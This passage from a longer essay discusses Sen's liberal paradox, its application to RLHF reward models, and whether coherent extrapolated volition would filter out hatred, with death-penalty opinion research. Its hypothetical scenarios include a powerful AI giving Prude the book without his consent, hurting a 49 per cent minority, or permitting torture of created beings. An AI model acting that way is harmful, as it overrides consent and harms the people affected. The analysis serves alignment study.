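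Prude ranks c first, then a, then b. The gap between c and a concerns his own reading. The gap between c and b concerns Lewd's, and it is larger because it includes the first gap. Lewd ranks a first, then b, then c. The gap between b and c concerns his own reading, and the larger gap between a and c concerns Prude's. Each man also wants the opposite of what the other wants for himself, so both are meddlesome in Blau's sense.

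With two people and one private pair each, a loop can arise only if both are meddlesome. Blau therefore proposed that both rights lapse when both people meddle. Unanimity then prevails, and Lewd does not get the book. If either man did not meddle, both would keep their rights. An obvious objection is that people most need a right when others badly want to interfere.

The remedy does not work for larger groups. In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Carl each own a house with a shabby front. Each newly painted front is worth 2 to everyone in the street, and painting one costs its owner 5.

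| Who paints | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann and Ben | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ann, Ben and Carl each decide whether to paint their own house. Ann would rather nobody painted than paint alone. If only Ann paints, Ben would rather not join her, and if Ann and Ben both paint, Carl would rather not join them. If each person has the final say over their own house, "nobody paints" ranks above "only Ann paints", which ranks above "only Ann and Ben paint", which ranks above "all three paint". But everyone prefers "all three paint" to "nobody paints", so the ranking is circular.

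None of the neighbours is meddlesome, because each loses 3 by painting and gains only 2 when another neighbour paints. They also don't count as meddlesome under Blau's test, which uses only their rankings. Excluding meddlesome people therefore would not prevent the conflict. In a group of three or more, mild interests in many other people's conduct can add up to a unanimous preference that conflicts with everyone's control over their own.

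It is harder to say how often the conflict arises. For two people and four options, Blau found it in 4 of the 5,625 possible pairs of rankings, and he expected it to become rarer as groups grew. In *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, Dougherty and Edward found that it became more common in computer simulations. They placed people and 50 options at random on a square, assumed that everyone prefers nearer options, and gave each person the final say over some randomly chosen pairs. With three people and one pair each, 1.5 per cent of trials produced a contradiction. With 41 people, 27 per cent did, and with ten pairs each, practically all did.

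Those figures do not show that meddling is common. With 41 people, everyone agreed on fewer than four of the 1,225 pairs of options on average, so most of the contradictions came from people's rights conflicting with one another. Rights over random pairs are bound to conflict more than rights over one's own walls. Blau's count has a different weakness. It treats all rankings as equally likely, but real disapproval tends to concentrate on the same few subjects, such as sex and religion.

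### Waiving a right

People's rights over their own walls can conflict even without any unanimous preference. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the example of a man and a woman who each have the right to paint their own walls white or yellow. He wants his walls to match hers, and she wants hers to differ from his. Whatever the colours, one of them wants to change their own walls and has the right to, so no combination respects both people's rights.

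Gibbard's remedy was to make rights *alienable*, meaning that a person can give them up. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes it as a system that assigns options to individuals, who hold alienable rights over them. Prude has a right to c over a. If he insists on it, Lewd can use his own right to b over c, and Prude ends up with b, which he likes least. Prude does better if he waives his right and reads the book. Option a then wins, which both men prefer to b.

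*Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, includes a version of the story in which they make this bargain openly. Lewd hopes the book will corrupt Prude into liking pornography, and Prude thinks it is less dangerous to read it himself than to let Lewd have it, so they agree that only Prude will read it. Chang thinks liberals should welcome this solution. In his view, rights protect people whose interests conflict with those of others, and enforcing a right that nobody wants to invoke serves no one. He would give the Pareto principle priority and let fairness settle cases in which people disagree.

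The bargain is hard to enforce, though, because once Prude has the book he would rather not read it. Lewd would need some way to check that he is reading and not just turning the pages, and such supervision seems to conflict with respecting Prude's liberty. Gibbard's rule also infers the waiver from the two men's rankings, without waiting for Prude to agree. A person can prefer a to b and still refuse to trade his right away, perhaps because he thinks nobody should make such deals. An AI that applied the rule to its model of Prude's preferences would give him the book without asking for his consent.

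*The Distribution of Rights in Society* finds neither Gibbard's proposal nor Blau's completely satisfactory. It offers other weakened notions of a right but acknowledges that these also have deficiencies.

### Rights as limits on what a society decides

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to treat a right as determining how society ranks two options. On Nozick's view, a right lets its holder settle some feature of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. If I have a right to choose the colour of my walls and I choose pink, the options in which they are white are no longer available, so nobody has to rank them.

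According to Suzumura, Nozick's remark led several economists, including Robert Sugden in 1985, to describe rights in terms of game theory. On this approach, a right is a set of actions that a person may take, and the outcome results from the permitted actions people choose. In the version with two copies, Prude may leave his copy closed and Lewd may open his. Both do so, and no step requires a combined ranking that could form a loop.

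This fits the ordinary idea of liberty better than Sen's condition does. Cohen, in *Social Choice*, observes that an all-knowing, benevolent and non-paternalistic dictator would satisfy Sen's condition. If the dictator always gave Lewd the book because Lewd wanted it, Lewd's preference would fix the ranking, but Lewd would not control anything. Similarly, a machine that predicts what people want and then provides it could meet Sen's condition while leaving nobody a decision to make.

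On Nozick and Sugden's view, only Lewd reads the book, but both men still wish that only Prude did. Nozick and Sugden remove the contradiction by denying that society must act on this unanimous preference. They also assume that someone has already settled which actions belong to whom, and people's preferences alone are not enough to determine that.

Redefining freedom does not always help either. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account, in which people are free if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this account is formally very close to Sen's and leads to a version of the same inconsistency.

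### Preferences a person does not want counted

In his 1976 article "Liberty, Unanimity and Rights", Sen proposed resolving the conflict by limiting the Pareto principle. He distinguished having a preference from wanting it to count in a social decision. Lewd may be delighted by the thought of Prude reading the book and still think his delight is no reason to make Prude read it.

Craven describes a version of this idea that Suzumura worked out in 1978. A "liberal individual" asks society to count only the preferences of his that are compatible with what other people want in their own protected spheres. Suppose Lewd is such a person. He prefers a to c, but Prude has the final say between those two and prefers c, so Lewd withdraws that preference. He then cannot submit both a over b and b over c, because together they imply a over c. He keeps b over c, which concerns his own reading, and withdraws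 a over b. The submitted preferences are no longer unanimous on a and b, so the loop disappears and Lewd reads the book.

The result is the same if Prude is the liberal one, or if both men insist on all their preferences but a third member of society declines to submit a preference for a over b. The Pareto principle applies only when everyone submits the same preference, so one liberal in a population of millions is enough to keep it from applying.

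Craven went further and treated liberalism as a fact about people's preferences instead of a rule that society imposes. On his definition, I am liberal towards my neighbour over two books if I want him to read whichever one he prefers. He also imagined a stronger form, in which a man who prefers yellow socks to green ones would accept losing two teeth in a fight to protect a society where others can wear what they like. Craven proved that if people's preferences depend on one another only through agreements of this kind, liberty and the Pareto principle do not conflict. The drawback is that liberty then lasts only as long as enough people support it, though Craven thought this was true of actual societies anyway.

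Coherent extrapolated volition contains an idea close to Sen's. Yudkowsky recognised that someone might have a desire that she would not want included in her volition. Ruth might still think her neighbour's novel obscene, however much she learned, and yet not want a machine to take it away from him. Sen and Yudkowsky would both leave out her preference about his reading because she would want them to. This answers the complaint that whoever filters preferences is imposing their own values. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, instead asks the AI field to set a non-negotiable floor that rules out many preferences people have, whether or not they would withdraw them.

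Sen's liberal holds back because the decision belongs to someone else, whereas Yudkowsky's version rests on a person's hopes for her own character, so it would also cover a smoker who wishes he had no craving. Someone who is proud of her disapproval has no such reason to disown it. She might still have Sen's reason, but CEV has no list of protected spheres that she or the machine could use to determine where she ought to hold back.

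CEV doesn't require unanimity, so one person's restraint cannot block a preference that billions share. A large part of humanity would have to withdraw the same wish. Otherwise, the machine could face Prude and Lewd's problem on a larger scale. Prude and Lewd agree only that a is better than b, and CEV needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Read literally, CEV might act on their agreement by preventing Lewd from reading the book alone, even though their liberty would lead to him doing so.

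CEV does not contradict Sen's theorem, because it is not required to give an answer for every combination of wishes. It can leave options open or shut itself down. Whether the conflict would arise depends on what people still want for one another after extrapolation, and on how many of them would want those wishes to count.

### The theorem and AI trained from human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Mishra treated the people who compare answers as voters. He concluded that no democratic version of RLHF can respect both unanimity and the private ethical preferences of more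 than one voter, and that RLHF therefore cannot align an AI with everyone.

Mishra's example has two voters and three answers to whether a political party is fascist: it is (1), it is not (2), and it is too complicated to classify (3). Voter A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and voter B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra treats A's preference for 3 over 1 and B's preference for 2 over 3 as rights, and wrongly finds an inconsistency. The ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the only preference the voters share, which is for 3 over 1.

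The example would produce a loop only if B ranked the answers 1, 2, 3. Both voters would then prefer 1 to 2, and the example would match Prude and Lewd exactly. But B is supposed to feel strongly that the party is not fascist, and under this ranking his favourite answer would be the one that calls it fascist. The example also lacks a private sphere, because what a model tells the public about a party is not one voter's own affair in the way the colour of his walls is.

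The theorem does not depend on the example. It applies to any rule for combining feedback that meets Sen's conditions, even one invented by a single wise official, so the conflict is not peculiar to democracy. The theorem is weaker than Mishra's broadest claim, that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen proved that some combinations of preferences, though not necessarily all, force society to override either a right or a unanimous wish, and he did not prove that every person loses something.

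Reward models give every answer a score, so they do not get stuck in loops. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score, the standard training method ranks answers by their *Borda score*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. If Prude and Lewd each compare every pair of options, option a wins three of its four comparisons, option c wins two and option b wins one. The reward model would therefore favour option a, as the utilitarian sum does. It would also favour option a if developers first reduced each comparison to a majority verdict, as some do.

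This procedure does not record whose reading is at stake. In its ideal form it satisfies the Pareto principle but violates minimal liberalism, and in practice it may violate both. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters, and recall a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues about reward models of a simple linear form. Even the best-fitting model of that kind can give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

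Mishra recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users instead of one for everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists personalisation among the alternatives to a single reward model trained on pooled judgements. Separate models would let Prude and Lewd each have the assistant he wants. But as in the case with two copies of the book, if each man cares more about what the other's assistant says than about what his own says, both may prefer an arrangement in which neither has the assistant he would choose for himself.

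Direct replies to Mishra's use of Sen are scarce. A student essay by aashishreddy, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, applies it to an earlier proposal in Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). Korinek and Balwit accept that no AI can follow a complete ranking of society's preferences, and suggest aligning it with the partial ranking that people broadly share. According to the essay, they would have the AI fall back on fundamental rights where people disagree. The essay objects that Sen's theorem is a problem for this fallback, and the example of Prude and Lewd supports the objection. Both prefer a to b, and their rights settle the two pairs they disagree about, so applying agreement first and rights second reproduces the whole loop.

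The AI could avoid this conflict by applying unanimity before rights. It would first discard any option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, which removes b, and then let rights decide between the remaining options. Prude's right would then lead to c, and Lewd would not get the book, even though he has the same right as Prude to decide what he reads.

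## What extrapolation was expected to do to hatred and revenge

Prude and Lewd would have no conflict if each stopped caring what the other read. Sen's theorem takes people's preferences as they are, but Yudkowsky hoped that coherent extrapolated volition would filter out much of the hatred in them. A hateful wish might disappear when the machine extrapolated a person's preferences, or it might remain and be cancelled by other people's wishes.

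### Fred and Steve

The main example of someone giving up such a wish is Fred, the man who wanted the diamond. Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people believe in celestial beings of pure energy. He has decided to murder Steve and, when asked why, says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped.

The machine looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody. It extrapolates his growth over several years and finds that this hope gets stronger, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. It then traces his decision to kill Steve back to hatred, and finds that his concern for Steve's victims is a rationalisation. Finally, it works out that if Fred hated Steve less, he would repudiate the murder and be horrified that he had ever wanted it.

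Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include the murder. The decisive clause in the definition is "were more the people we wished we were". Self-knowledge would not be enough, since a man who learned that he was acting out of hatred might go ahead anyway. The machine may reduce the hatred in its model of Fred because Fred wants to stop hating. If he did not, it would be replacing him with someone nicer. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which sets out the moral theory behind the proposal, argues that taking a pill that made you think it right to murder children would not make the murders right. By the same reasoning, a pill that made a vengeful man gentle would not reveal what he had really wanted, unless he had wanted to take it.

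In a simpler version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky would not call killing Steve for him "helping Fred." He added that he would not kill Steve in any case, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. But his question was only whether the murder would help Fred, and the machine's extrapolation of Fred is limited to the same question. If the extrapolated Fred still wanted to kill Steve, Steve's safety would depend on what Steve and everyone else wanted.

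Fred is an easy case, because he already disapproves of hatred and has no other real reason to kill. The other three Freds in this table are invented.

| Fred | What he wants after extrapolation |
|---|---|
| He hates Steve and wishes he hated nobody | He no longer wants to kill him |
| He hates Steve because he wrongly believes Steve killed his brother | He probably loses the wish when he learns the truth |
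| He hates Steve, with good reason, and is proud of it | He may still want to kill him |
| He feels no hatred, but believes that murderers deserve to die and knows that Steve is one | He still wants Steve dead unless an argument changes his mind about what murderers deserve |

### Distance, muddle and spread

Yudkowsky called Fred's change of heart a medium-distance extrapolation. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her present self, and it also depends on how firm the steps leading to that volition are. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

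Fred would not readily agree that he should spare Steve, because he believes he is protecting people. He would first have to recognise his real motive and then become less hateful. Yudkowsky suspected that if people could routinely modify their own minds, we would call this a short-distance extrapolation. Fred's regret after losing his hatred would then seem as ordinary as his regret after opening the wrong box.

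Yudkowsky did not think people should do this to one another, because they are bad at extrapolating one another and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept Fred's answer. Removing hatred therefore requires the machine to go further with each person than Yudkowsky thought a friend should, and this is safe only if the machine is much better at predicting people than people are.

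Yudkowsky's example of *muddle*, or self-contradiction, is a man who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Hatred can be muddled in the same way. A man might want his former wife to be miserable, yet feel guilty whenever she is. If many people's hatred is like this, it would carry less weight when the AI measures coherence.

*Spread*, or unpredictability, would be high if Fred forgave Steve in half of the futures the machine considers and killed him in the other half. The machine should then treat neither outcome as what Fred wants. A person's wish to be better can increase spread as well as reduce it, because being undecided about what kind of person to become may make someone unsure about many other things.

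Distance, muddle and spread count more heavily against making something happen than against preventing it. Yudkowsky wanted our wiser future selves to be able to stop us from doing things we would regret, even if we could not yet understand why. This protects Steve, because the horror Fred would later feel counts against killing him even if it is some distance away. But much hostility is a wish to prevent something, such as a marriage between people of different religions, and the lower standard for prevention helps those wishes too.

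### What each clause could remove

Some hostile wishes depend on mistakes and might disappear if people knew more. People may want to expel a minority because they believe that it spreads disease or that a god demands its removal. But if the police have the right man, more knowledge may not change Ruth's wish about the robber. It could even give her new enemies, because full knowledge would include any betrayals she had never discovered and who was responsible for them.

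Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster" also covered thinking better. He described someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler method after another week of thought. This clause could remove a wish to harm people as a means to something else. A shopkeeper who wants thieves flogged because he thinks nothing else will stop them might find a gentler method that works. But someone who wants a thief to suffer for its own sake might only find a more effective way to cause that suffering.

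*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* relies on a similar distinction in treating a dictator's cruelty as largely a way of staying in power. It also supposes that Putin already has everything he wants and faces no pressure to keep control of Russia. But the 2004 definition has no clause that makes people rich or secure before the machine determines what they want.

Extrapolating people as if they "were more the people we wished we were" could remove the wishes they are ashamed of. Ruth only quietly enjoys the thought of her colleague failing, and she may well wish she were more generous. Yudkowsky distinguished "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we, being human, wish we were. But people are often proud of their moral disapproval and their sense of justice. Ruth might wish she cared more about obscenity, or never let a criminal off lightly. A man ashamed that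 he was too timid to avenge his brother might want revenge more after extrapolation.

With the clause "had grown up farther together", Yudkowsky wanted the machine to include the social influences that make people kinder. It might leave out influences people would judge not worth including (his example was trash-talk television). The clause could remove prejudices that last only because two groups rarely meet. After fifty years as neighbours, Ruth might stop thinking of the newcomers as newcomers. But people also learn hatred from one another, and fifty years is long enough for new grievances. People may also lose their malice but keep the rule that went with it.

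None of these clauses requires extrapolation to make people kinder. Yudkowsky imagined programmers from al-Qaeda who wanted to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but who were careful enough to fear that they might be wrong. He thought they would advise him to extrapolate all of humanity to medium distance, because they would expect everyone to see the truth of Islam by then. Yudkowsky himself expected people to become more humane by his own standards. He and the programmers could agree on the procedure while expecting incompatible results, so their agreement would not be evidence that hatred would disappear.

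### Revenge on the Capulets and a ban on green shoes

Arbital later added two examples. In one, a person wants revenge on the Capulets, the family in *Romeo and Juliet*. A long conversation about how revenge affects civilisations over time might dissuade him. In the other, a person campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of kindness. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

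The argument about civilisations would persuade someone who cares more about the long-term effects of revenge than about the revenge itself, but only if revenge has those effects. Among humans, one killing can start a feud that lasts for generations. A superintelligent machine might be able to harm the Capulets and prevent retaliation, which would remove most of the reason for restraint. The man would then have to be persuaded that the Capulets do not deserve to be harmed, or that harming them is wrong even if they do.

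The campaigner against green shoes has a meddlesome preference and, like Fred, a motive he would disown. He changes his mind when he sees the printout because he thinks bitterness is a bad reason for a law. If Ruth saw a similar printout showing that disgust was behind her preference about her neighbour's novel, she might reply that disgust is the right response to an obscene book.

Arbital describes extrapolation in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments, and more *reflectivity*, which means greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. This version has no separate clause for a person's hopes for her own character. Self-control could still help Fred, since the part of him that disapproves of hatred could overrule the part that hates. But a man who wanted revenge could also use it to suppress his pity. Arbital acknowledges the further question of which parts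 of a self should control the others.

According to Arbital, the machine may remove hatred only through arguments that people would endorse as valid. This excludes tricks such as a pattern of rotating spirals, which a superintelligence might discover, that changed people's minds by interfering with their brains. The theory also rejects the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade any mind. A machine that cares only about making paperclips could understand every argument against killing people and still not care. Human beings have much more in common with one another than with that machine, but according to Arbital, they probably do not all share the same underlying moral standards. There may therefore be people whom no valid argument would talk out of revenge.

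### Whether hatreds cancel

Some hatred might survive extrapolation without affecting what the machine does, because opposing hatreds could cancel out. People often asked Yudkowsky how the machine would force their wishes to agree. He replied that it would not, but that there were reasons to expect agreement. His examples of mutual hatred were Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, he wrote, love everyone, so their wishes add up, "coherent like the photons in a laser".

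Yudkowsky compared love to photons and hatred to particles like electrons. Any number of photons can share the same physical state, which is why the light waves in a laser can reinforce one another, but two electrons cannot share a state. To illustrate the analogy, suppose two groups each have 100 members, of whom 90 want the other group to suffer and ten want everyone to do well. If the machine polled everyone on whether to harm the second group, 90 people would be in favour. The second group's 100 members and the ten well-wishers in the first would be against, so the proposal would lose by 110 to 90. A proposal to harm the first group would lose by the same margin. Both proposals fail because the 180 people who hate are split between two opposing aims, while the 20 well-wishers want the same thing.

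When two groups hate each other, the second group's wish not to be harmed opposes the first group's wish to harm it. The second group's hatred does not directly oppose that wish, because it is about different people, so the second group would be just as safe if it hated nobody.

Two groups that hate each other can even agree on an outcome that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose each group has 100 people and no well-wishers, and each person gives every member of the other group a weight of −0.02 in the formula from the discussion of Martin. If everyone loses one unit of welfare, each person loses 1 and gains 100 × 0.02 = 2 from the other group's losses, so all 200 people prefer that outcome. Real people may not add up their enemies' losses in this way. But if they did, their hatreds would cancel only if the machine treated harm to each group as a separate question, and Yudkowsky did not specify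 how it should divide up such questions.

The argument is weakest when many people hate one small group. Suppose that in a population of one million, 600,000 people want a sect of 1,000 to disappear, and the remaining non-members are indifferent. These 600,000 people all want the same thing, so their wishes add up as well as those of Gandhi and King. If strength and numbers simply multiply, each sect member would have to oppose the sect's disappearance 600 times as strongly as each hostile person wants it, just to balance the two sides.

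Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote. In his illustration, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. The stronger preference would have to be about six times as strong per person. A very small group would need strong feeling to count for much more than that, and whether it should is a separate question. Universal goodwill would protect the sect better. If 300,000 of the indifferent people came to care about everyone, the opposition to the hatred would be hundreds of times larger. The sect would then be protected because people's preferences had changed, not because hatreds had cancelled out.

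Large groups can be in danger too. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Many voting rules satisfy the *Condorcet criterion*, which requires them to choose any option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. An AI that followed such a rule would hurt the 49 per cent, however mild the majority's wish was. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would give up its wish if pursuing it risked a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk. Coherence in the 2004 sense should prevent this outcome, because nearly half of humanity would strongly oppose it.

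Even when hostile wishes cancel out, their targets may not be safe. The AI is meant to leave options open where people's wishes conflict. In Arbital's example, people agree that they do not want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should protect them from the machine and leave the toppings to them. If the wishes for and against the sect balanced exactly, the AI would not attack the sect, but it would have no instruction to defend it either. The majority could still persecute it by ordinary means. The AI would protect the sect only if enough people agreed that nobody should persecute it, or agreed on a broader rule with the same effect.

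### If only a fifth of people are nice

Yudkowsky considered the objection that most people are "no-good rotten bastards" whose extrapolated wishes would be no better than their present ones. He replied that anyone who makes this complaint is comparing people with something nicer, and that the idea of something nicer comes from a human mind. Extrapolation is supposed to use people's capacity to recognise and reject a bad outcome. He did not want to build a machine that extrapolated compassion and left out hatred, because the judgement that compassion is better is already part of what the machine would extrapolate.

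This shows that some people judge hatred to be bad, but not how many would apply that standard to themselves. Yudkowsky thought that most people probably had some wish to be better. But he called his intuition about this "worthless reasoning" and noted that kind people may be overrepresented in what we read and remember.

Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people were nice, or would become nice through extrapolation. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80 per cent from voting to send themselves to hell. But they might adopt a rule that anyone who owns computing power can do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them, because the rule would not harm the 80 per cent themselves. They might also vote to exclude the 20 per cent from the process, or to make sure that the 20 per cent grew up to be selfish too. He called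 this "a real possibility" under the proposal as he then understood it.

Most of these people need only be indifferent, not hateful, toward the beings that a few of them would torture. The created beings do not yet exist when the machine extrapolates humanity, so they have no wishes that could oppose the rule. Like Ruth's hens, they can be protected only by other people's external preferences, which Dworkin wanted to leave out of the count.

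If a minority's strong opposition can counter a majority's weak preference, it is not obvious why the 20 per cent would lose. Arbital addresses this in a later version, the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90 per cent of people would be content with a world where they had rights but could own artificial people as slaves and hurt them. They would also enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that their preference would outweigh even the minority's strong objection. Arbital stipulates that any reasonable method of extrapolation would give this result, so a better method would not help.

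This undermines the usual reasons for letting everyone's wishes determine the future. The minority who built the machine might want to be fair to the other 90 per cent, but that would be unfair to the artificial people. They might hope that humanity's combined judgement would be wiser than their own, but in this scenario they would still reject its conclusion after extrapolation. Arbital therefore suggests a check in several steps:

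1. The machine extrapolates everyone.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and they vote yes or no on the result without being able to edit it.
3. If they vote no, it extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject this too, the machine shuts down.

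Arbital argues that nobody could fairly complain about the third step, because someone who thinks it is acceptable to ignore other people when he has the power to do so has no grounds for objecting when they leave that part of him out. But the step is aimed at indifference, and it would not remove some hostile wishes. A devout man might consult everyone and care about their welfare even if he had absolute power, and still believe that sinners ought to suffer. The votes would not necessarily stop him, since the other contributors might agree with him.

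As a simpler safeguard, the 2004 proposal let the programmers refuse to run the machine or appoint a *Last Judge*, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky told a worried reader that the machine could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things", but that the Last Judge would have to approve them first. He also saw why such a judge might make a mistake. Someone from the America of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by marriages between Black and white people. As the judge, that person could reject a future better than his own time because of a hostile external preference.

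Yudkowsky wrote that he would decline to help people get some things, even if their extrapolated wishes for those things were coherent. He thought a CEV should decline too, though he described this as one person's opinion. The definition contains no step that would make it decline, because he refused to write his own list of rights into the machine. By 2023, in a note on Arbital, he was considering the possibility that 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else.

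In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolation would seek out "the light in human nature", then added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." He hoped, but did not promise, that it would remove hateful and vengeful wishes. That hope depended on a prediction about what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think, and the definition of CEV does not guarantee that the prediction is right.

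## Whether knowledge and reflection remove the wish to punish

Yudkowsky's hope combined two predictions. One was that hostile wishes mostly rest on mistakes, or on impulses that people would disown if they saw them clearly. The other was that people would agree more as they learned more and grew up together. Either prediction could be right without the other. People might lose every false belief about criminals and still disagree about what criminals deserve, or they might all come to agree that criminals deserve to suffer.

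### Retribution as a settled belief

Thomas's *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty* attributes American support for capital punishment to two widespread beliefs. One is that executions deter crime, and the other is that certain acts are so offensive that death is the right punishment "regardless of whether it serves any other end". Statistics about murder rates can refute the first belief but have no bearing on the second.

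Immanuel Kant wrote that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison because he deserved it, even though his death could no longer protect the society or deter anyone in it. Kant reached this conclusion after a lifetime of moral philosophy, so it is hard to dismiss as an impulse or a factual mistake. Religious people who have studied their scriptures for decades may be just as sure that God requires certain punishments.

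Reflection can also extend a wish to punish. Ruth wants one robber to be miserable because he robbed her mother. If she asked herself what makes that right, she might decide that he deserves it for what he did. She might then decide that every other robber deserves the same, including the ones she feels sorry for.

A defender of CEV could answer that beliefs about desert are rationalisations of anger, as Fred's concern for Steve's victims was. That is probably true of some people. But Ruth could learn that anger first drew her to her belief and still think it is true, just as someone can reach a correct political view because of a grudge.

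*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, argues that knowledge gives people new goals as well as better ways of reaching old ones. A hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief might, with another education, have become a vegetarian mathematician, but according to the post this doesn't mean that he wanted to do mathematics all along. Similarly, fifty years of education might turn a vengeful man into a gentle one by giving him new values. A commenter replied that the machine would ask the wiser man what his earlier self should get, rather than give the earlier self whatever the wiser one enjoys. This works for films, since a person can still recommend one he has already seen. It helps less with revenge, because the gentle man would answer according to his own values, and the vengeful man may not accept him as a judge.

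### Whether thinking further drives people apart

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, another LessWrong post, that the proposal's two parts, coherence and extrapolation, conflict. He imagined a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. We can learn very little from their ideologies about whether they are rude or kind to the people they meet, more about how they vote and which charities they support, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Practical limits and other people have never tempered their ideals on that scale. He thought one person's paradise would almost always be hell for the others, so "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes".

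External preferences make up a larger share of what people want at each step. A Marxist's manners concern his own behavior, but his plan for the universe is almost entirely about what other people do and get. If Armstrong is right, extrapolation could give the AI more wishes about other people to reconcile.

One commenter answered that the machine should give its model of a fundamentalist the same concrete expectations about the future that the machine has, rather than model his reaction to the bare statement that God does not exist. This would remove most of the abstract thinking that worried Armstrong. Another commenter expected people to compromise on a joint plan, because cooperation has grown through history. But people could accept such a plan without giving up their hostile wishes. A third commenter pointed out that living together makes people's behaviour converge, but not necessarily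 their values.

Armstrong suggested combining humanity's wishes before extrapolating them. That would make agreement easier to find, but the machine would start from whatever prejudices most people share today. Neither he nor the commenters gave data on how people's ideals change as they reflect.

### Justice Marshall's prediction

Researchers have tested a narrower version of Yudkowsky's expectation for decades. In *Furman v. Georgia*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down existing death sentences, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that opinion polls were of limited use in judging whether a punishment was cruel and unusual. He asked instead what people would think if they were "fully informed as to the purposes of the penalty and its liabilities" (quoted in Verdict's *What the American People Really Think About Capital Punishment*, 2021). This is close to asking what people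 would want if they knew more. Marshall predicted that informed people would find the death penalty shocking, unjust and unacceptable.

Marshall made an exception for people who supported the death penalty as retribution, because he did not expect facts to change their minds. He could set their support aside because he held that retribution alone was not a legitimate goal for a punishment. CEV has no rule against retribution, so its designers cannot set that support aside.

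Cochran's *The Marshall Hypotheses* lists three predictions that researchers took from Marshall's opinion: people who know more about the death penalty support it less, information turns people against it, and information has no effect on those who support it for retributive reasons. *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) reviews the main tests of these predictions. The earliest was *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (Vidmar and Sarat, 1976), which Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer followed with a longer Canadian experiment in 1981. The criminologist Robert Bohm measured his students' opinions before and after he taught them a course on the death penalty (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, 1991). Wright, Bohm and Jamieson studied another course in 1995.

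| Test | Participants | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidmar and Sarat | 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts | A short essay, in a session lasting an hour | Support fell substantially, but most people did not become opponents |
| Vidmar and Dittenhoffer | 39 Canadian undergraduates | A 3,500-word essay, library reading and group discussion | About half were in favour beforehand; afterwards 24% were in favour and 71% against |
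| Bohm, Clark and Aveni | 272 students in Alabama, 190 of them in the course | 40 hours of classes over four weeks | Support fell modestly, and most of the class remained in favour |
| Wright, Bohm and Jamieson | 106 students, 38 of them in the course | A course covering cost, racism and deterrence | Support fell slightly |

Only the Canadian experiment came close to confirming Marshall's main prediction, and it was the smallest. Bohm's students chose to take his course, so they may have been unusually open to changing their minds.

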